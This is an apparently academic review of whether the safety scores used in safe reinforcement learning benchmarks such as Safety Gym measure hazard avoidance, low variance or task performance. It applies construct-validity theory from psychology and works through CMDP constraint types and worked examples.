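# Construct validity of safety scores in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

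## Safe reinforcement learning, its standard scores, and construct validity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every time step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the rewards. One complete run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Designers choose rewards so that a high return means good work. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel it leaves at the right door.

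Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and some errors do damage. Safe reinforcement learning aims to train agents that do their task and avoid harm, both during and after training. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with a common scoring method. Alongside the return, these benchmarks report a safety score, usually a count of how often the agent does something its designers penalise. This count may measure how well an agent avoids hazards, but it might instead reflect how little the agent's results vary between episodes, or how good or bad the agent is at the task. Which of these it measures is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability.

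### Reward, cost and the constraint

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Beside the reward $r_t$, the environment emits a second signal at each step, the cost $c_t$, which is above zero when the agent does something that the designers have designated unsafe. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

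Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ an episode it generates, $T$ the episode's last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over episodes. A person picks the cost threshold $d$, commonly 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argued that the field should standardise on this formalism. The argument started from systems safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A designer who can specify only a reward must include hazards as a penalty, without knowing in advance how safe a given penalty will make the agent. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. With a threshold, the designer can specify the safety requirement directly. The paper added that safety requirements tend to have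 a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer, and that the threshold marks this point.

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets a threshold of 25, and so does an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth. To distinguish between them, researchers can constrain the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a given fraction of episodes, taken from the worst. For the worst tenth of episodes, the CVaR of cost is 25 for the first agent and 250 for the second. CVaR can also describe returns, where the worst episodes are the ones with the lowest return. It then measures something different, because an episode can go badly for the task without involving a hazard.

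To train an agent under a constraint, many researchers use a Lagrangian method, which subtracts cost from reward with a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. While cost is above the threshold the weight rises, and once cost is below it the weight falls again towards zero.

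### The Safety Gym scores

Ray and colleagues published their argument with Safety Gym, a suite of 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box through clutter. Each step has a cost of 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, and 0 otherwise. A total cost of 25 therefore means that 25 steps in the episode were unsafe.

Before Ray and colleagues proposed three numbers for each training run, researchers had no agreed way to compare methods. Some looked at learning curves and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while others counted entries into undesired states over the whole of training. The first two numbers, average return and average cost per episode, describe the finished agent. The third, the cost rate $\rho_c$, is the total cost over all of training, including every accident, divided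 by the number of steps taken.

They called the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defended it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and unlike a raw total, the rate allows a comparison between runs of different lengths. It also shows whether the average training episode met the constraint, which it did when $\rho_c T_{ep}\le d$, where $\rho_c$ is the cost rate, $T_{ep}$ is the average episode length and $d$ is the threshold. For 1,000-step episodes and a threshold of 25, this means a cost rate of at most 0.025. They conceded two weaknesses. In a very long run, the average can hide a terrible start, and a run whose cost swings wildly can end with the same rate as a run whose cost is constant, although the first is plainly worse.

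They described a two-step rule for comparing agents, while allowing that other situations may call for other rules. First, any agent over the threshold ranks below every agent that meets it. Second, between two agents that meet it after equal amounts of training, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other.

With a threshold of 25, the rule ranks an agent that achieves almost nothing at a cost of 24 above one that completes the task very well at a cost of 26. When both agents are under the threshold, the rule doesn't rank them if one has both the higher return and the higher cost rate, so it often leaves two methods unranked. It also ignores their final costs, so a final cost of 2 has no advantage over a final cost of 24 except through any reduction in cost during training. "Safer" under this rule can therefore mean that the finished agent is better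 or that it incurred less cost during training, and a reader has to check which.

To combine environments, Ray and colleagues divided each number by the one that an unconstrained agent, trained on reward alone, reached in the same environment. For the final cost they used only the excess over the threshold:

$$\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{E}-d)},$$

where $J_c^{E}$ is the unconstrained agent's cost in environment $E$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because the excess never goes below zero, caution in one environment cannot make up for a violation in another. The unconstrained agent also becomes the unit of measurement, and a method's normalised score depends on how much trouble that agent happened to get into.

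### What psychologists mean by construct validity

These numbers are exact because a simulator counts steps without error. It is doubtful, though, whether the counts justify a word like "safe". Psychologists faced the same problem with test scores. A committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 introduced the term construct validity, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the classic account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people, such as anxiety proneness, that shows itself in test performance but that nobody can observe directly.

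They contrasted this with simpler cases. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks may care only whether the score predicts good work later, and can check this by correlating scores with later work. A spelling test may simply sample the words pupils ought to know. Construct validation is needed when no outcome or list of items adequately defines the thing measured.

For anyone who cares only about simulated circles, a cost score is like the spelling test score: it counts entries into a forbidden circle, which are the bad behaviour itself, so it needs no further interpretation. But Ray and colleagues modelled their environments loosely on practical safety problems in robotics and meant them to measure progress on safe exploration in general. Using the score for that purpose means interpreting it as more than a count of entries.

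Cronbach and Meehl use an invented test X to show how to support a claim about what a test measures. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no defence if X is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures anxiety proneness, they must consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, and test them against further findings. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. These near-zero correlations provide much of the evidence against the ambition explanation, which would have predicted larger ones.

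A theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable things, however sketchy, connects such findings. Cronbach and Meehl called this theory the nomological network. Without a shared network, people cannot usefully disagree about the evidence. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the second can conclude from the same data that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes that it does not. The word "safety" is at least as open to different interpretations as "aggressiveness".

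They also catalogued the sorts of evidence available, several of which carry over to artificial agents with little change:

- Groups that ought to differ should differ. A scale of attitudes to the church separated churchgoers from others, and failure to do so would have counted heavily against it. The match should not be perfect either, since attendance is not the attitude.
- Experimenters can intervene and see whether the score moves as it should. Coaching that raises a test score and also improves schoolwork is good news for the test; coaching that raises only the score is bad news.
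- Watching people at work on the items can reveal what a low score comes from. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the score means something else.
- Mathematical analysis of the scoring can rule an interpretation out. Such an analysis of "empathy" tests, in which a judge predicts how someone else will answer a questionnaire, found that the scores depend on habits the judge brings to everybody, so that they cannot serve as evidence of insight into a particular person.

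Construct validity is a matter of degree, and it can sometimes be bounded. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a relevant laboratory problem, we can tentatively say that at least 36 per cent of the variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test valid.

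### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not just track some other construct. Campbell and Fiske required both, because a test can fail by correlating too well with a test of something else. Their classic example was a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, and correlated more strongly with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

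They also pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that the method itself affects the scores. In data on schoolchildren from the 1930s, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected the raters' general opinion of a child far more than the child's courtesy. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and arranges all the correlations in one matrix.

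The matrix below does this with invented numbers for three traits that a safety score might reflect. The first method uses the cost, variance of return and mean return that a benchmark logs in simulation. The second runs the same agents on a physical robot while an observer counts collisions and completed tasks. For both methods, a high score means more hazard avoidance, less variance or better performance.

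| | Hazard avoidance, simulator | Low variance, simulator | Task performance, simulator | Hazard avoidance, robot | Low variance, robot | Task performance, robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard avoidance, simulator | (.90) | | | | | |
| Low variance, simulator | .70 | (.85) | | | | |
| Task performance, simulator | .20 | .15 | (.95) | | | |
| Hazard avoidance, robot | **.45** | .50 | .10 | (.80) | | |
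| Low variance, robot | .50 | **.55** | .05 | .60 | (.80) | |
| Task performance, robot | .15 | .10 | **.75** | .20 | .15 | (.90) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, the agreement of a measure with a repetition of itself. The bold values show how well the two methods agree about the same trait. Campbell and Fiske wanted the bold values to be clearly above zero. They also wanted each one to exceed the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods, as well as the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, they wanted the pattern of relations among the traits to be similar in every part of the matrix.

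Task performance passes easily. Hazard avoidance has some convergent evidence, a correlation of .45, but the simulator's cost score correlates more strongly with low variance, at .50 on the robot and .70 in the simulator. An engineer who picked agents by this cost score would be selecting for steady results at least as much as for few collisions. The drop from .70 to .50 when the method changes suggests that part of the overlap comes from the simulator itself. The rest could be real, since a careful agent may also be a steady one, but the label "hazard avoidance" would still need better evidence.

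The matrix is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because the samples are small. Psychologists usually compute its correlations over hundreds of people, but Ray and colleagues compared only five algorithms, and a correlation over five points is very weak evidence. Researchers can enlarge the sample with agents trained using different random seeds and thresholds, but the correlation then depends on which agents they include. If every agent ends up at the same cost threshold, cost hardly varies and so can hardly correlate with anything. If the thresholds range widely, cost and return may rise together only because a looser limit allows more of both.

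### One concept, a rival, and the question of use

Psychologists first treated predictive, content and construct validity as separate kinds of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that all of them provide evidence for a single judgement about what a score means and what actions it justifies. The US professional standards for testing take a similar view, defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*).

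Messick named two ways a score can misrepresent a construct. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, as a cost function would if it penalised contact with an obstacle but ignored a near miss at full speed. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the score. It can make the test too hard for some people, as when a history exam requires advanced reading, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage on a reading test. If a robot gets a low cost because it hardly moves, that would be an example of irrelevant easiness.

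What counts as irrelevant is open to argument, as Messick admitted. For example, skill in communicating mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of a test of "mathematical power". Steering skill is similar, since a clumsy agent hits obstacles that it was trying to avoid. Whether that skill counts as part of hazard avoidance or of task performance depends on the definition one starts with.

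Messick divided the evidence for construct validity into six aspects: content, the processes behind the responses, the structure of the scoring, generalisation to other settings, relations with other measures, and consequences. The structure of the scoring is easy to overlook in a benchmark. Adding up costs assumes that they are comparable, and Ray and colleagues made this assumption explicit when they wrote that equal sums of costs typically carry equal risk. The assumption is substantial when a simulated robot incurs the same cost for breaking a vase as for hitting a pedestrian.

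Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant, and researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. This standard is hard to meet for personality tests but more practical for trained agents, because an experimenter can alter an agent's inputs at will. If a low-cost agent still scores well after an experimenter removes the hazards from its sensor readings, its sensing of hazards was not what kept the cost low. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied the causal view to a safety benchmark for language models and found that no single attribute accounted for the scores.

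Borsboom and his co-authors treat validity as a property of the test. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds instead that one validates a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, by setting out the argument from score to conclusion and checking each step, and that bolder claims need more support. Kane's view seems the more useful starting point for benchmarks, because people use the same cost score for such different purposes. The claim that an agent spent fewer than 25 steps per episode in penalised states needs almost no support. The claim that its training method produces agents that avoid hazards needs a good deal, and the claim that the agent is fit to work near people needs even more. Kane adds that support for an interpretation does not carry over to a use. A cost score could be a fair measure of hazard avoidance in simulation but a poor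 basis for choosing a warehouse robot. Borsboom's demand for a causal process can still serve as a test of one step in such an argument.

Each kind of evidence becomes a question that one can put to a cost score. The sections that follow take them in this order.

| Kind of evidence | Question about a cost score |
| --- | --- |
| A shared definition of the construct | Do researchers who call an agent safe mean the same thing? |
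| Mathematical analysis of the scoring | Can an agent do well on cost and badly on return variance or mean return, and the reverse? |
| Content and scoring structure | Which events add to the cost, with what weights, and which hazards are missing? |
| Group differences and processes | Does the score separate agents trained to avoid hazards from agents trained on reward alone, and from agents that do nothing? |
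| Convergent and discriminant evidence | When researchers score the same agents in several ways, which scores agree? |
| Change under intervention | How far does the score move with the threshold, the tuning or the random seed? |
| Generalisation | Does a low cost survive a changed environment or a physical robot? |
| Interpretation and use | Do published claims stay within what the scores can support? |

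## What researchers have meant by safety

Researchers have called an agent safe for at least five reasons: it stays out of dangerous states, its results vary little, its return never falls as it learns, it can undo what it has done, or it leaves its surroundings undisturbed. The field's best-known survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), has a definition wide enough for most of these. It describes the subject as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", and the "and/or" means that performance alone can qualify.

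They sorted methods by whether they change the learning algorithm's objective or the way the agent explores. That is useful for someone building an algorithm, but the categories don't correspond to different meanings of safety. One category contains both methods that subtract the variance of the return from the average return and methods that subtract the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash. Another category, "constrained" methods, includes methods that limit variance or require a minimum return, so a constrained method in 2015 might have had no separate cost signal.

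### Staying out of dangerous states

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to learn to control industrial plants without damaging them. They called a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

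Their simulated gas turbine shows why they needed the grades. The agent raises, keeps or lowers the fuel $f$ in steps of 0.05, and high fuel makes a damaging "humming" $h$ in the combustion chamber grow. The reward is

$$r = 4f^2-\Big(\frac{h-f/5}{5}\Big)^2,$$

and a transition is fatal if $r$ is below −1. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 5, the reward is about 2.3, nearly twice what the best policy averages. But the state is supercritical: whatever the agent does next, a fatal transition follows within two steps.

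Ray and colleagues cite this work for the definition in which people label states as safe or unsafe and a safe agent never enters the unsafe ones. In the original, however, the label comes from the reward. At a fuel level of 0.5, a humming level of 8 gives a reward of −1.5, which is fatal. At a fuel level of 0.95, the same humming gives a reward of about 1.2, which is not fatal, because the extra power offsets the humming. If humming is what damages the turbine, this definition permits more of it when the turbine is producing more power. The definition belongs under hazard avoidance because that is its intent, but its measure of safety also reflects task performance.

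### Low variance and good worst cases

Other researchers started from chance. Even the best policy can have bad episodes in a random environment, and an average hides them. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned against relying on expected value and proposed the minimax criterion, which picks the policy with the best worst case. (Heger's policies minimise a "cost", but this is the single quantity the agent optimises, not a second signal as in a CMDP.)

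García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. One averages 311 but can return as little as 44, and the other always returns 310, excluding a later reward that both receive. The first policy's expected return is one point higher, but its worst case is 266 points lower, so minimax selects the second. Under minimax, severe events that may never happen can determine the whole policy. García and Fernández report that an agent trained this way in a simulated cliff world was so pessimistic that the method could do more harm than good.

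A less extreme approach is to penalise the variance of the return. García and Fernández object that variance can understate rare, severe losses and that it counts unexpectedly good episodes as risk.

Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, looked for unpredictability in single steps instead of whole episodes. A temporal-difference error, $\delta$, is the gap between the return an agent predicted before a step and its revised estimate after it. They called a state and action more "controllable" when the average size of this error was smaller:

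$$C(s,a)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta|\,\big].$$

The agent then chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\omega\,C(s,a)$, where $Q$ is its estimate of future return and $\omega$ sets the weight on predictability.

Gehring and Precup first tried their method on a grid where an ordinary move had a reward of −1 and a move out of a "slippery" patch had a random reward between −12 and 10. The random rewards also averaged −1, so the patches were no worse than the other squares on average, and they contained nothing harmful. The method steered agents away from the patches and towards what Gehring and Precup called "safer parts of the environment", which in this experiment were simply the parts with predictable rewards.

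### Return that never falls

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, used safety in another sense, to mean that updating a policy doesn't make its performance worse. Policy iteration alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and switching to the actions that look best. No new policy is worse than the last if the estimates are exact, but performance can fall and then oscillate if they are approximate. Pirotta and colleagues had their algorithms choose the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement and stop when they found no improving policy. A longer paper with the same title, by Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), derived a tighter guarantee. It is the new policy's estimated advantage minus a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from a baseline, typically the old policy.

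The 2013 tests used chain-walks, where an agent moves along a row of states, and blackjack, neither of which contains a hazard. The guarantee is about task performance, so an agent that gains reward by causing harm satisfies it as long as its reward doesn't fall.

### Reversibility and side effects

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the ability to get back. Their examples include a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out of it and a helicopter that cannot recover by itself after a crash. Suppose someone recalls the agent at time $T$, which may be random. Its exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe (here $\delta$ is a chosen probability, not an error) if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

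$$\Pr\big(\text{agent reaches home}\;\big|\;\pi_o\text{ until }T,\ \pi_r\text{ afterwards}\big)\ge\delta,$$

where the probability also takes in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known, so they enforced a stricter condition that is easier to check.

They also argued against defining safety by a list of safe states. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, and the other repeats an action until it is certain to end in a trap, so the shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. This is a good objection to banning individual states, but a weaker one to limiting total cost, which also depends on how often the agent visits a state.

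Defining safety as reversibility fits none of the three constructs. A Safety Gym robot that drives through a hazard circle can still return to where it started, although each step inside the circle adds to its cost. A robot cook that breaks an egg has done something irreversible but not hazardous. Ray and colleagues reject the definition because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones, though they accept it as a rule of thumb for some robots. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which steers a rover over unknown terrain, must both satisfy a safety constraint and keep a way back.

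Krakovna and colleagues, whose 2018 work Ray and colleagues summarise, were concerned with side effects, meaning the damage an agent does because nobody told it what to leave alone. This resembles hazard avoidance, but a cost function can count only events that someone has listed. Other researchers call an agent safe when it acts in accordance with human preferences. This definition could include any of the others, depending on what people prefer.

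### The case for a separate cost

Ray and colleagues first argued for constraints on the grounds that it is difficult to choose a penalty for hazards. They added that even if a fixed penalty eventually produces an agent that avoids hazards, it does not ensure that the agent meets the safety requirement while it is still learning.

They then discussed methods that define safety through the return from a single fixed reward: steady improvement, a limit on variance, a minimum return, or a risk measure such as CVaR. They wrote that all of these "inappropriately conflate task performance specifications and safety specifications".

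This argument is about whether designers can find a reward function that penalizes harm by the right amount. Ray and colleagues themselves appeal to the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward functions can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes, to show how much a cost function can cover. Anyone who accepts that hypothesis must allow that such a reward function exists.

Defenders of return-based measures can point to cases where designers apparently have built harm into the reward. García and Fernández discuss a 2009 helicopter-control contest in which a crash brought a huge negative reward. They reasoned that the winner, which had the highest total reward, must also have kept crashes down. When harm dominates the reward like this, the episodes with the lowest returns are the crashes, so a limit on low returns is in effect a limit on crashes, and a second signal for safety would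 add little.

But a reward that looks reasonable can easily put the wrong weight on safety. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80, so an agent that maximises the average per trip goes through the crowd until someone destroys it. By then it has completed 99 deliveries on average and earned 8,910 points. A robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip.

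The worst trip through the crowd earns nothing and the worst detour earns 80, so minimax picks the detour. Expected return also favors the detour if it is added up over a long enough working life. In this example, then, risk on return tracks the destruction of the robot, but not injuries to people in the crowd, because the reward has no term for them. Researchers therefore need to check whether each reward function reflects harm. Even when it does, a low return alone doesn't show whether the robot hurt someone or was merely slow.

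The claim that variability is itself a danger is harder to dismiss. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper on the subject, experience had shown that many applications need robust control that accounts for the variance of the return. Gehring and Precup provide some evidence. They trained agents to hover a simulated helicopter in random winds, ending episodes early if it crashed or drifted away. Across 50 runs per setting, agents that preferred predictable states learned significantly faster and stayed up longer than agents that ignored predictability. They acknowledged that preferring easy states may lead an agent away from the best policy.

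For a hovering helicopter, unpredictability is plausibly a sign that the controller is losing control. However, the same method also kept agents away from harmless patches on the grid, so its success with the helicopter depends on what causes the variation there. A policy can also have low variance and still lead to disaster. Hans and colleagues observed that minimax and similar criteria reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning in a deterministic environment, where nothing varies. Their turbine is deterministic, so a fixed policy that wrecks it from a given starting state will wreck it the same way every time. Geibel and Wysotzki made a related point about random environments, where a policy with a small variance can still carry a large risk.

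Critics of constraints also say that designers can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. A learned cost can still be wrong, however. They also conjectured that "don'ts" are easier to learn and transfer than "dos". For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. They gave reasons for this conjecture but did not test it experimentally.

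Choosing the threshold is similarly difficult. García and Fernández list this among the main drawbacks of constrained methods, since a poor choice makes them too permissive or too restrictive. Ray and colleagues' argument works best when an engineer already knows how much exposure to a hazard is acceptable; otherwise, a threshold of 25 is about as arbitrary as a penalty weight. Their case for recording cost separately is stronger than their case for training with constraints, because a separate count of harmful events makes even an agent trained on a single reward easier to judge.

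### What a constraint promises

Researchers who agree on a separate cost still have to decide what to limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations of five types. An expected constraint limits an average, a chance constraint limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode, and an "almost-sure" constraint must hold with probability 1. Expected and almost-sure constraints can apply to the total over an episode or to every step.

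The two agents from the earlier CVaR example show the differences. The steady agent has 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while the erratic one has 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and both agents spread their unsafe steps evenly over the episode.

| Type of constraint | Example of a limit | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
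| Expected total | At most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average | Passes | Passes |
| Chance | Any unsafe step in at most 10% of episodes | Fails | Passes |
| Expected, per step | At each step, an average cost of at most 0.025 | Passes | Passes |
| Almost-sure total | At most 25 unsafe steps in every episode | Passes | Fails |
| Almost-sure, per step | No unsafe step in any episode | Fails | Fails |

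Which agent is safer depends on the constraint. The erratic agent is safer under the chance constraint, and the steady one is safer under the almost-sure constraint on the total. The expected constraints don't distinguish between them, even when the limit applies to every step, because they still average over episodes.

Wachi and colleagues also worked out how the types relate. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

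$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A limit on the expected total therefore also limits the chance of any violation, but only a small limit is informative. With the usual threshold of 25, the inequality gives an upper bound of 25 on a probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The threshold would have to be 0.01 to guarantee by this route that no more than 1 per cent of episodes contain an unsafe step.

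They also proved that one can rewrite any expected-total constraint as an expected per-step constraint. The limit at each step is the average budget the policy has left after its earlier costs. Because this limit depends on the policy, a designer cannot write it down in advance. The same method turns an almost-sure total constraint into an almost-sure per-step constraint whose limit changes over time.

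Algorithms for constraints on totals are usually designed to meet them once training has finished, while algorithms for almost-sure per-step constraints are typically designed to guarantee safety during training as well. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter almost-sure constraints usually lead to lower reward. They also note that the widely used software libraries mostly implement the two constraints on totals, expected and almost-sure.

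They put the ability to return home and limits on the variance of return outside this framework, under "other" formulations. All seven main formulations begin with a cost function or a set of unsafe states. The mathematics requires only that the cost at each step lie between 0 and 1, so a designer could use it to penalise slow deliveries as easily as collisions, even though the formulations look like definitions of hazard avoidance.

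## Mathematical cases where hazard avoidance, low variance and task performance diverge

A CMDP defines reward and cost as separate functions and doesn't require any relationship between them. For example, a delivery robot could follow one of three policies. Policy A drives through a hazard in every episode and earns a return of 10. Policy B goes around the hazard and earns 8 or 4 with equal probability, depending on traffic. Policy C stays put and earns 0.

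| Policy | Mean return | Variance of return | Worst return | Episodes with a hazard entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The policies rank A, B, C on mean return. On variance, A and C tie for first and B comes last. On hazard entry, B and C tie for first and A comes last.

Suppose an agent maximises its mean return minus $k$ times the variance, with $k \ge 0$. Policy A scores 10, B scores $6-4k$ and C scores 0, so the agent chooses A and enters the hazard whatever $k$ is. If A were unavailable, a $k$ above 1.5 would put C ahead of B, and the robot would stand still. If the agent is instead penalised by $\lambda$ for entering the hazard, A scores $10-\lambda$ and B scores 6, so B is the best policy once $\lambda$ exceeds 4. Hazard entry alone does not distinguish B from C, although only B delivers anything.

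Whatever numbers the example uses, no statistic of the return can measure hazard avoidance unless the reward changes when the agent enters a hazard. Suppose the designers move the hazard from A's route to B's and leave the rewards and traffic unchanged. Every return stays the same, and so does every statistic of the returns, including the variance, the worst case and the CVaR, but A and B swap their hazard entries.

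### Lowering variance without avoiding anything

Policy B can reach zero variance without changing its route by throwing away 4 points in every good episode, which lowers its mean return from 6 to 4. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) warns that a decision maker who has received unexpectedly large rewards early on may likewise seek out losses later to keep the variance small.

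One of their proofs contains a small example of this. The agent can stop immediately and earn 0, or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose whether to collect 1 more. Always collecting the extra point gives a mean return of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the variance must be zero, an agent that can't remember the result of the gamble has to stop immediately and earn 0. An agent that can remember it can collect the extra point after losing the gamble and decline it after winning, so that its total is always 1. The problem contains no hazard, so the variance limit lowers the return without making the agent any safer.

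A learner can avoid the oddity by judging single actions instead of whole episodes, as Szlak and Shamir (2021) do in *Replay For Safety*. But an action can have a variable reward without being hazardous, and vice versa.

Return variance can also miss negative rewards within an episode. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) gives an example of two policies with zero return variance, one of which receives a reward of −10 along the way. The paper proposes reward volatility, which measures how much rewards vary from step to step and does distinguish the two policies. This measure would help if the −10 represented damage that later rewards offset, but it would not help with policy A, because driving through the hazard does not affect A's rewards.

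### Risk as the probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk without using the return at all. They had in mind systems such as a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return there is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to make the yield figure also reflect the cost of an explosion, for example when it affects human lives. Instead they marked some states as error states, which end the episode. The risk of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $x$ is

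$$\rho^{\pi}(x)=\Pr(\text{the agent reaches an error state}\mid \text{it starts in }x\text{ and follows }\pi).$$

They proved that this probability is also an expected total cost. Give every step a cost of 0, except the step that leads out of an error state into a dummy final state, which has a cost of 1. An episode can contain that step at most once. Its total cost is therefore 1 if the agent reached an error state and 0 if it did not, and the average of such a number is the probability that it equals 1:

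$$\rho^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t \,\Big|\, x_0=x\Big].$$

A limit on the probability of disaster is an ordinary CMDP constraint if the cost can occur only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a similar equivalence under the same condition.

Safety Gym does not meet the condition. Its episodes continue after the robot enters a hazard, and every further unsafe step adds to the total cost $C$. The expected cost is then a product:

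$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\Pr(C>0)\times\mathbb{E}[C\mid C>0].$$

When the mean cost per episode is 20, every episode may contain an unsafe step, or only one in fifty may, if the affected episodes have an average cost of 1,000. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on the probability of a collision as "not equivalent" to limits on expected cumulative cost, but adds that with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on collision probability.

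Researchers can restore the equality by giving each episode a single score, 1 if its total cost exceeds some limit and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the probability of exceeding the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that these scores give the agent very little to learn from during training when violations are rare.

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried their definition of risk on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. The agent earned a point for reaching either of two goals, and about a fifth of its moves went in a direction it had not chosen. Error states carried no penalty, but reaching one ended the episode before the agent could score, so maximising return and minimising risk gave similar results. The highest-return policy had an average return of 0.46, and the lowest-risk policy 0.442. The lowest-risk policy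 met a 13 per cent risk limit from all 25 non-error squares, and the highest-return policy met it from 23.

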